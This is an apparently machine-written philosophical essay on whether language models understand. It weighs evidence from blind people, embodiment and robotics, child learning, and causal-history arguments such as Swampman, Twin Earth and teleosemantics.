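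Some associations with colour also seem to come partly from language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that men with this condition, about 8% of men of European descent, connect colours with emotions in the usual way.

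However, people can know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when they sorted them. Sight may matter less for knowing what colour things are than for treating colour as important.

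These results count against the claim that nobody can understand anything about colour without seeing it. They do not show that language alone is enough, because blind people can touch, hear, smell and move. A critic can say that these other senses ground most of blind people's words, and that they build their concept of colour from those words. Nobody has learned a language without any senses, so evidence from people can't refute this reply.

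### The same colour task for people and GPT-4

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours helps one object in each pair do its job.

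All three groups estimated more colours for the more colourful purpose. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a sighted reference group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual sighted or blind people. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 matched blind people (0.60) better than sighted people (0.23). With only 30 pairs, this gap may be due to chance.

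The explanations differed too. A blind participant said that a fairy tale book is for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but for the manual it cited "most I've seen", a phrase it presumably picked up from sighted writers. That explanation is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-4 reached its estimate, but the estimate can still be good.

### Which features of concepts models learn

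Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, six covered the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?"), and five covered movements of parts of the body. The table shows the number of scales on which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

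| Type of scale | Number of scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and similar | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, perhaps because people rarely write about which muscles they use. But even though GPT-4 has no hands, its ratings for hand and arm movements were closer to a typical person's than one person's were to another's. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that predicts the average person's ratings well can agree with each person more closely than other people do.

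Xu and colleagues also asked whether learning from images helped. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, and found that the newer model in each pair had improved more on scales closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the GPT models and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Ratings for touch improved too, so what a model learns from pictures may carry over to another sense. But the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training to settle this, so the comparison between Gemini and PaLM may be safer, though it showed a weaker effect.

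The low scores show that the models could not predict certain facts about human experience. That matters when judging whether they understand how people experience flowers, and much less when judging whether they understand how flowers reproduce. The ratings themselves do not measure understanding. Someone born blind who honestly rated how much they experience a rainbow by sight would disagree with almost every sighted person, and nobody would conclude that they don't know what a rainbow is.

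Models may also have information about experience without mentioning it. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 among people. The models matched people more closely when asked for ratings, and the researchers found internal features related to sensation, movement and emotion in two models. Like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them, the models seem to have information that they do not use as sighted people do.

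### Models that see, use tools or control robots

Many current models take in images and sound, so Harnad's argument no longer applies to them as it stands. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that developers often connect a model to tools, and sometimes to machinery. Software carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. This arrangement fits the definition of an agent that van Duijn and colleagues use: something that acts, observes the effects and adapts.

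Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 turned camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. It had connected words to an object through images and movement as well as through other words, which is much of what Harnad asked for.

Searle had already rejected this type of reply. He said that even if the symbols entering the room came from a camera and the ones he handed out moved a robot's arms, he would still be manipulating symbols he didn't understand. But a person's eyes also send the brain only electrical pulses. If those pulses can contribute to a person's understanding, Searle needs another reason why a camera's signals can't do the same in a machine.

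A tool can also connect a model with something no human sense can detect directly. A model that reads a tide gauge at Dover every ten minutes gets its information the same way an oceanographer does. The gauge would help the model report the current water level, but would hardly affect its ability to predict what a second Moon would do to the tides. An examiner who credited the model with understanding only after the gauge was connected, even though its answer about the second Moon had not changed, would be relying on the wrong thing.

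It is also unclear how much of a body is needed. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' paper, suggests that partial access to the senses may be enough for humanlike concepts. Evidence from people supports this in the case of movement. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that five people born without arms or hands could recognise, predict and remember hand and arm actions as well as other people could.

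Some philosophers think a system must have needs of its own, as well as sensors and motors, before it can understand. Living things have such needs, and Goddu and colleagues think models do not. A robot with a camera would not have them either. But anyone who makes such needs a condition of understanding the tides should explain what hunger or thirst contributes to an explanation of the tides.

### How much a child hears and a model reads

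The argument from childhood usually starts with the difference in data. In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that language models learn from roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a child. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Llama 2, a 2023 model, was trained on two trillion tokens. If each token were a whole word, someone hearing seven million words a year, a high estimate for a child, would need about 286,000 years to hear them all.

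Frank suggested several possible reasons why children need so much less language than language models do. Children may be born with useful knowledge, they see and touch what people are talking about, and they choose what to attend to and whom to ask. Researchers also give children less demanding tests, which makes the gap in ability look larger than it is.

Researchers have since tried training models on amounts of data closer to a child's. The 2023 BabyLM contest limited entrants to 100 million words, about as many as a child in a talkative household hears in 14 years. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the best entry did about as well as Llama 2, so a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of English grammar. But in the 2024 contest, entries did little better than chance on questions about basic physical and social facts. Entrants that year could also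 train models on pictures, but none of those who did beat the organisers' own models.

In another experiment from 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When they gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model learned to connect some words with things from a small part of one child's experience, although it couldn't reach for anything itself.

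### Children who discover and models that transmit

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that children and language models differ in the type of learning they do, as well as the amount. They likened language models to writing, printing and libraries, which help people pass on what others have already found out. They argued that children also discover new things by acting on the world and checking what happens.

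Researchers asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which goes with compasses but doesn't help; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove. Across a set of such problems, about 85% of children aged three to seven and about 95% of adults chose objects like the teapot. GPT-4 did so 76% of the time, and the other models did worse. In related experiments, children worked out which objects set off an unfamiliar machine by trying them, while models given similar evidence in words did poorly.

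As an argument about what understanding is, this rules out too much. If people could understand only what they had discovered for themselves, hardly anyone would understand the tides, because Newton discovered the explanation and everyone since has learned it from a teacher or a book.

The evidential argument is better because it predicts that models will do badly where nobody has written down the answer. GPT-4's results gave it only modest support. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This is strong evidence against the argument, since there was no published proof to repeat. Yiu and colleagues allowed for such progress by ending their title with "(Yet)".

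They could reply that a mathematician can discover a proof without observing anything, while a child at an unfamiliar machine has to decide what to try next. That distinction is fair, and an examiner can test it by giving an agent and a child the same new machine and the same number of tries. If the agent does badly, that would show that it is weak at learning from experiments, but not that it fails to understand the things it answers questions about correctly.

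### The slow learner

Suppose two students can answer the same ten new questions about altered tides equally well, but one understood the explanation at first hearing and the other needed three years, a private tutor and a thousand practice questions. The first student is a more efficient learner, and a teacher might sensibly prefer them for an advanced course. But an examiner would not mark the second student's paper lower because they took longer to learn.

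All that practice makes a high score a little less informative, as it would for any candidate, so the examiner should ask questions unlike any of the thousand the student practised on. If the student still does well, the examiner can disregard how slowly they learned. The same is true of a model that needed trillions of words to learn.

Efficiency matters when it is what we are judging. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, the slow student and the model are less intelligent than the quick student, but all three may understand the tides equally well.

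### Which targets need a body

The requirements for understanding something depend on what it is, and in each case we can check whether we apply the same requirements to people.

| Target | What it plausibly requires | How we treat people |
|---|---|---|
| What red looks like | The experience of seeing red | We accept that someone born blind doesn't know this |
| How to ride a bicycle, as a skill | A body that has practised | We deny the skill to someone who has only read about it |
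| What makes a good tackle in football | Knowledge of bodies, though perhaps not one's own practice | We credit a coach who has never been able to play |
| Telling a rhino from a hippo by sight | Eyes or a camera | We don't expect it of blind people |
| Why two bananas usually have the same colour | No sight | We credit people born blind |
| Why there are two high tides a day | No particular sense | We never ask whether a student has seen the sea |

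A text-only model falls short in the first two rows, but so do some people, and for the same reason. We don't infer that someone born blind understands nothing, so inferring that about the model from these rows would be a double standard.

The last two rows are compatible with one consistent form of the asymmetry argument. Someone can hold that every word ultimately depends on some contact with the world, and that people born blind have this contact through their other senses while a text-only model has none. No human case can refute this. But many models now have cameras, microphones or instruments, so supporters of the argument can't use it against every model unless they explain why that kind of contact doesn't count. An examiner who would pass a blind student from Mongolia on the tides can't fail a model with such sensors for never having been to a beach, though the examiner can still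 set it new questions because it has read so much.

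## Whether the right causal history is part of understanding

Someone could accept that a model can understand the tides without having seen a beach or had a childhood, and still object that it acquired its answers in the wrong way. New questions and probes test only a system's present state, but some facts about a thing depend on its past. An exact physical copy of a married man would not be married, because the copy never had a wedding. If understanding also depends on the past, two systems could match in every answer and every internal state while only one of them understood the tides.

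Chen and colleagues know of no one who has developed this idea into a general account of understanding. Most arguments for it concern something narrower that philosophers call content, which is what makes a word or a thought about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all.

### Swampman, the ant and Twin Earth

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But in a passage quoted in Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds*, Davidson wrote that he couldn't see how the replica could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

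One of his reasons was that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. This is hard to deny, since recognising someone, like being married, requires a past event. Working out what a second Moon would do to the tides doesn't obviously require a past event, and Swampman would answer the examiner's ten questions exactly as Davidson would have.

Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the line is not in itself a picture of anything. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts the example to ants at a picnic, which form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe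 Peano, since Kurt Gödel found the proof, but the ants have said nothing. However, the ants also couldn't answer questions about their sentence, so the example doesn't show that causal history matters when everything else is the same.

Putnam's Twin Earth is a better argument for that. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say "water" and believe the same things about it. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Their beliefs can't explain the difference, so it must come from the liquid each community has been talking about.

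Suppose Twin Earth also has a moon and tides. A student there who explains the tides is talking about different seas from ours, but may understand those tides as well as a student here understands ours. The example supports the claim that history helps determine what someone understands, but it gives no reason to think that someone with an unusual history understands nothing.

### Content from selection or learning

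Millikan and others use teleological theories to explain why history matters. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines these as theories on which what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts spread through evolution by pumping. Learning can similarly give a state a function, by preserving the state because of what it does.

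David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the theory to a monkey's alarm call. Suppose the call sends other monkeys up a tree. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumers, and on this theory the consumers' behaviour determines what the signal means. The call means whatever makes climbing a tree good for survival, such as a leopard nearby. If a monkey calls because a bush rustled and no leopard is near, the call is false. The mistake would be harder to explain if the call meant whatever caused it, since the rustling bush did cause it.

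Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, teleosemantics implies that his mental states have no content, or that he has no mental states at all, except perhaps feelings. In an informal survey, this implication was the main thing that put the author's colleagues off the theory.

Some defenders accept the implication. Millikan, Papineau and Karen Neander have also replied that the theory is about real organisms, so an imaginary one can't refute it. Chemists don't give up the claim that water is H₂O because someone can imagine rivers of XYZ. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory harder to use against language models, which it was not meant to describe. Read and Allesøe object to the story itself in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* (2019), arguing that it doesn't take seriously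 the fact that Swampman is created suddenly and in a different place from Davidson.

If learning can provide content, Swampman would begin to acquire thoughts as he learned from what happened to him, though defenders of the causal-history requirement would have to say how long this would take.

### Training as selection

A language model has the sort of history that Swampman lacks. Training repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors, so many of its internal states exist because of what they do. For example, the Othello model's record of the board helped it predict legal moves, so a defender of the theory can say that the record's function is to track the board. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". We can find out what the label is about by looking at the training pictures that had that label, which showed strawberries.

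The main objection to such theories, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are not definite enough to fix content. A frog shoots its tongue at flies, but evolution may have selected for catching flies, catching food, or hitting small, dark, moving things. The problem is worse for models. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote about the Moon, including their mistakes, so its states may have the function of tracking what people write about the Moon rather than the Moon itself.

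Later training may help give a model the right causal history. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that reference requires a standard connecting words to the world. On this view, current models acquire that standard mainly when people judge their answers. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also seem to write meaningful text. Automatic rewards for correct mathematics may suit the argument better than human judgements, since people sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood.

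The true counterpart of Swampman would be a model whose parameters came from coin tosses and happened to match a trained model's. A 140-gigabyte model contains 1.12 trillion bits, so the chance of this is one in:

2^(1.12 × 10¹²)

Selection-based theories imply that the coin-toss model understands nothing, even though it would give the same answers as its trained twin. But nobody will ever encounter such a model, and the models people use all came from training, so requiring selection or learning does not rule them out as a class.

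### Whether a model's words refer

Suppose all Luke has read about Peano is one false sentence on a website. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, but if he uses Peano's name in a message, the message is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say this is because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Putnam made a related point. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they rely on experts to tell the two apart. On Saul Kripke's version of this idea, someone can talk about zebras by being part of a chain of communication that began with zebras. Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply Kripke's version to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*.

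A model trained on the sentence that Luke read would receive a name with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because it learned only from strings of symbols. They don't claim to have shown that the words do refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to the community. They think the model looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

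They also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brain. He has little more information about the world than the octopus on the telegraph cable, but if he learned to hold fairly normal conversations, most people would accept that he was referring to things outside the chamber.

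But referring to something is much easier than understanding it. Luke can refer to Peano without understanding Peano's work, and a child can refer to the tides by asking what they are. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's explanation of the tides may really be about the tides, but the examiner still has to find out whether the model understands them.

### Intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that inheriting a word also requires intending to use it as others do. Kripke himself said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they are not using the name to refer to the emperor.

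Intentions also seem to settle what ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she said something false. If she did, "bat" referred to the animal because she intended it to. They think the outputs of language models mean nothing because models have no such intentions. Readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, and can still learn from them.

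Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require a conscious or explicit intention, only that Sita's thought about the animal explains what she says. This is a fair standard, and researchers can test whether a model meets something like it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it doesn't, partly because the model represents "bat" with the same numbers whichever kind is meant. But this is true only when the word enters the network. As Keller and Eisenmann explained, later layers revise the numbers to fit the context. Researchers have also shown that such internal states affect what a model says. When they replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill similarly argue that models have a kind of semantic intent, because their words come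 from structured internal states.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model cannot determine whether its numbers encode words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But a neuron cannot determine whether the pulses it receives began in an eye or an ear, and people still mean things by their words.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner raise a different doubt. Human communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit into longer plans, whereas the models of the time might at best keep up something similar for one conversation. Models that work on long tasks come closer to the human case, but it isn't clear why anyone would need long-term plans to mean the Moon by "Moon". Mandelkern and Linzen think reference could plausibly require, at most, an implicit intention to use words as one's community does. They warn against asking more of models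 than of children, who can refer to things without being able to explain how.

### Libraries and photocopiers

Even if models have no intentions, their text might have meaning the way a library book does. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea from Alison Gopnik's comparison of models with libraries and printing. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident, because whoever wrote the original words meant them to refer to him.

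Models also write new sentences, which a copier does not do. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words and structure come from human writing. They think the same sentence would mean nothing if a program had produced it by picking words at random. A language model is more like the name-replacing program. It reliably produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and it would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

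Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns. If people had written the same texts but meant very different things by them, training would have produced the same model. This may be true, but Izzy would also have turned out the same if he had seen the same text on his screen. People on Earth and Twin Earth also mean different things by "water" without any relevant difference in their beliefs. If this doesn't make their words meaningless, it isn't a good reason to call a model's words meaningless.

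Lederman and Mahowald see a bigger problem for the comparison with libraries. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, became paranoid during the Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, in which case the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

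The reference might instead come from the intentions of the people who gave feedback, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Lederman and Mahowald see problems with all of these, though they think the reader's intentions are the most promising. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, and on an account like Dennett's, that would be evidence that it really has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding it, as a photocopier does.

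### The exclusion argument

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues argue from the way models learn to the conclusion that they don't understand. Grzankowski and colleagues classify this as an exclusion argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Coherent text is evidence of understanding only if its producer learned language by communicating with others and working out what they had in mind.
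2. A language model learned by predicting text.
3. The coherent text it produces is therefore no evidence that it understands.

People who argue from next-word prediction usually claim that we don't need understanding to explain what a model writes. The exclusion argument has a stronger conclusion, that understanding can't explain it.

Grzankowski and colleagues place two burdens on anyone who argues this way. The first is to show that models lack what the argument requires. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Researchers have since found an internal model of the board in a network trained only on sequences of moves, and of a city in one trained only on sequences of turns. A model that learns to predict conversations, or to give answers that people prefer, may also learn to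 represent what people want. The training objective doesn't settle whether it does, so researchers have to find out.

The second burden is to show that understanding requires this history, which is difficult while cognitive scientists still disagree about what understanding depends on. Swampman has never communicated with anyone, so if the first premise is true, nothing he says shows understanding, not even a correct answer about a second Moon. Davidson might accept this, but anyone who finds it hard to believe has a reason to doubt the premise.

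### A model from another planet

A system's causal history can be evidence about whether it understands without being part of its understanding. Gilestro's example of a model from an extraterrestrial probe helps to separate these roles, because many people might more readily call that model intelligent than an identical one from Earth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner starts with a 0.5 probability that the model from the probe understands the tides and a 0.2 probability for the identical model from Earth. Both then pass two independent sets of new questions, each with a likelihood ratio of 16:

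| Evidence so far | Model from the probe | Identical model from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One set of questions | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Two sets of questions | 0.996 | 0.985 |

If history is only evidence, the gap should shrink as other evidence comes in, as Gilestro says. If history is part of what understanding is, more correct answers can't make up for the wrong history, and the examiner should try to find out where the model came from. Its makers may have trained it on our radio broadcasts, in which case its words could get their reference from our use of them. Or it may have come together by chance, like Swampman. An examiner who would doubt the model whatever its answers and origins is not basing that doubt on its history.

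### Applying a history requirement evenly

Davidson applied his view to a replica of himself, so he did not make an exception for people. The table shows how well several candidates would meet the main requirements.

| Candidate | Did selection or learning shape its internal states? | Did it get its words from a community? | Does it intend to use them as others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
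| Izzy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman on his first day | No | No | Disputed |
| Language model | Yes, through training | Yes, through its training text | Disputed |
| Coin-toss model | No | No | Disputed |

The table has no requirement that every person meets and every model fails. An ordinary language model does better than Swampman on the first two requirements.

A stricter requirement could exclude people too. A student might misread a bad textbook and reach the correct explanation of the tides by luck, like Kvanvig's reader with the book about the Comanche. An examiner who thinks understanding must come from a reliable source would have to fail this student, even if the student answered ten new questions correctly.

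*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) proposes a condition that depends on a speaker's social position instead of its history. To be committed to a claim, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge it and hold it responsible. No behaviour can show that a model meets this condition, by design, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could change that. Fenoglio treats the question of whether models understand as secondary. The condition would be too strict as a requirement for understanding, because a castaway with nobody to answer to can still understand the tides.

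To apply a history requirement evenly, its supporters have to describe the necessary history without mentioning species or materials, and accept the result for people as well as models. For the tides, the requirement might be:

> A person or model understands the tides only if the internal states it uses to answer questions about them acquired that role through evolution, learning or training that favoured correct answers over merely familiar ones.

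If understanding requires the right causal history, Swampman would lack it on his first day, however well he answered. A language model would lack it too if its training had only ever favoured matching what people wrote, but might have it if later training had rewarded solving problems correctly. But anyone who denies that the first model understands must also deny that a student understands if their teachers rewarded only reciting the textbook, even if that student can now work out what a second Moon would do to the tides.
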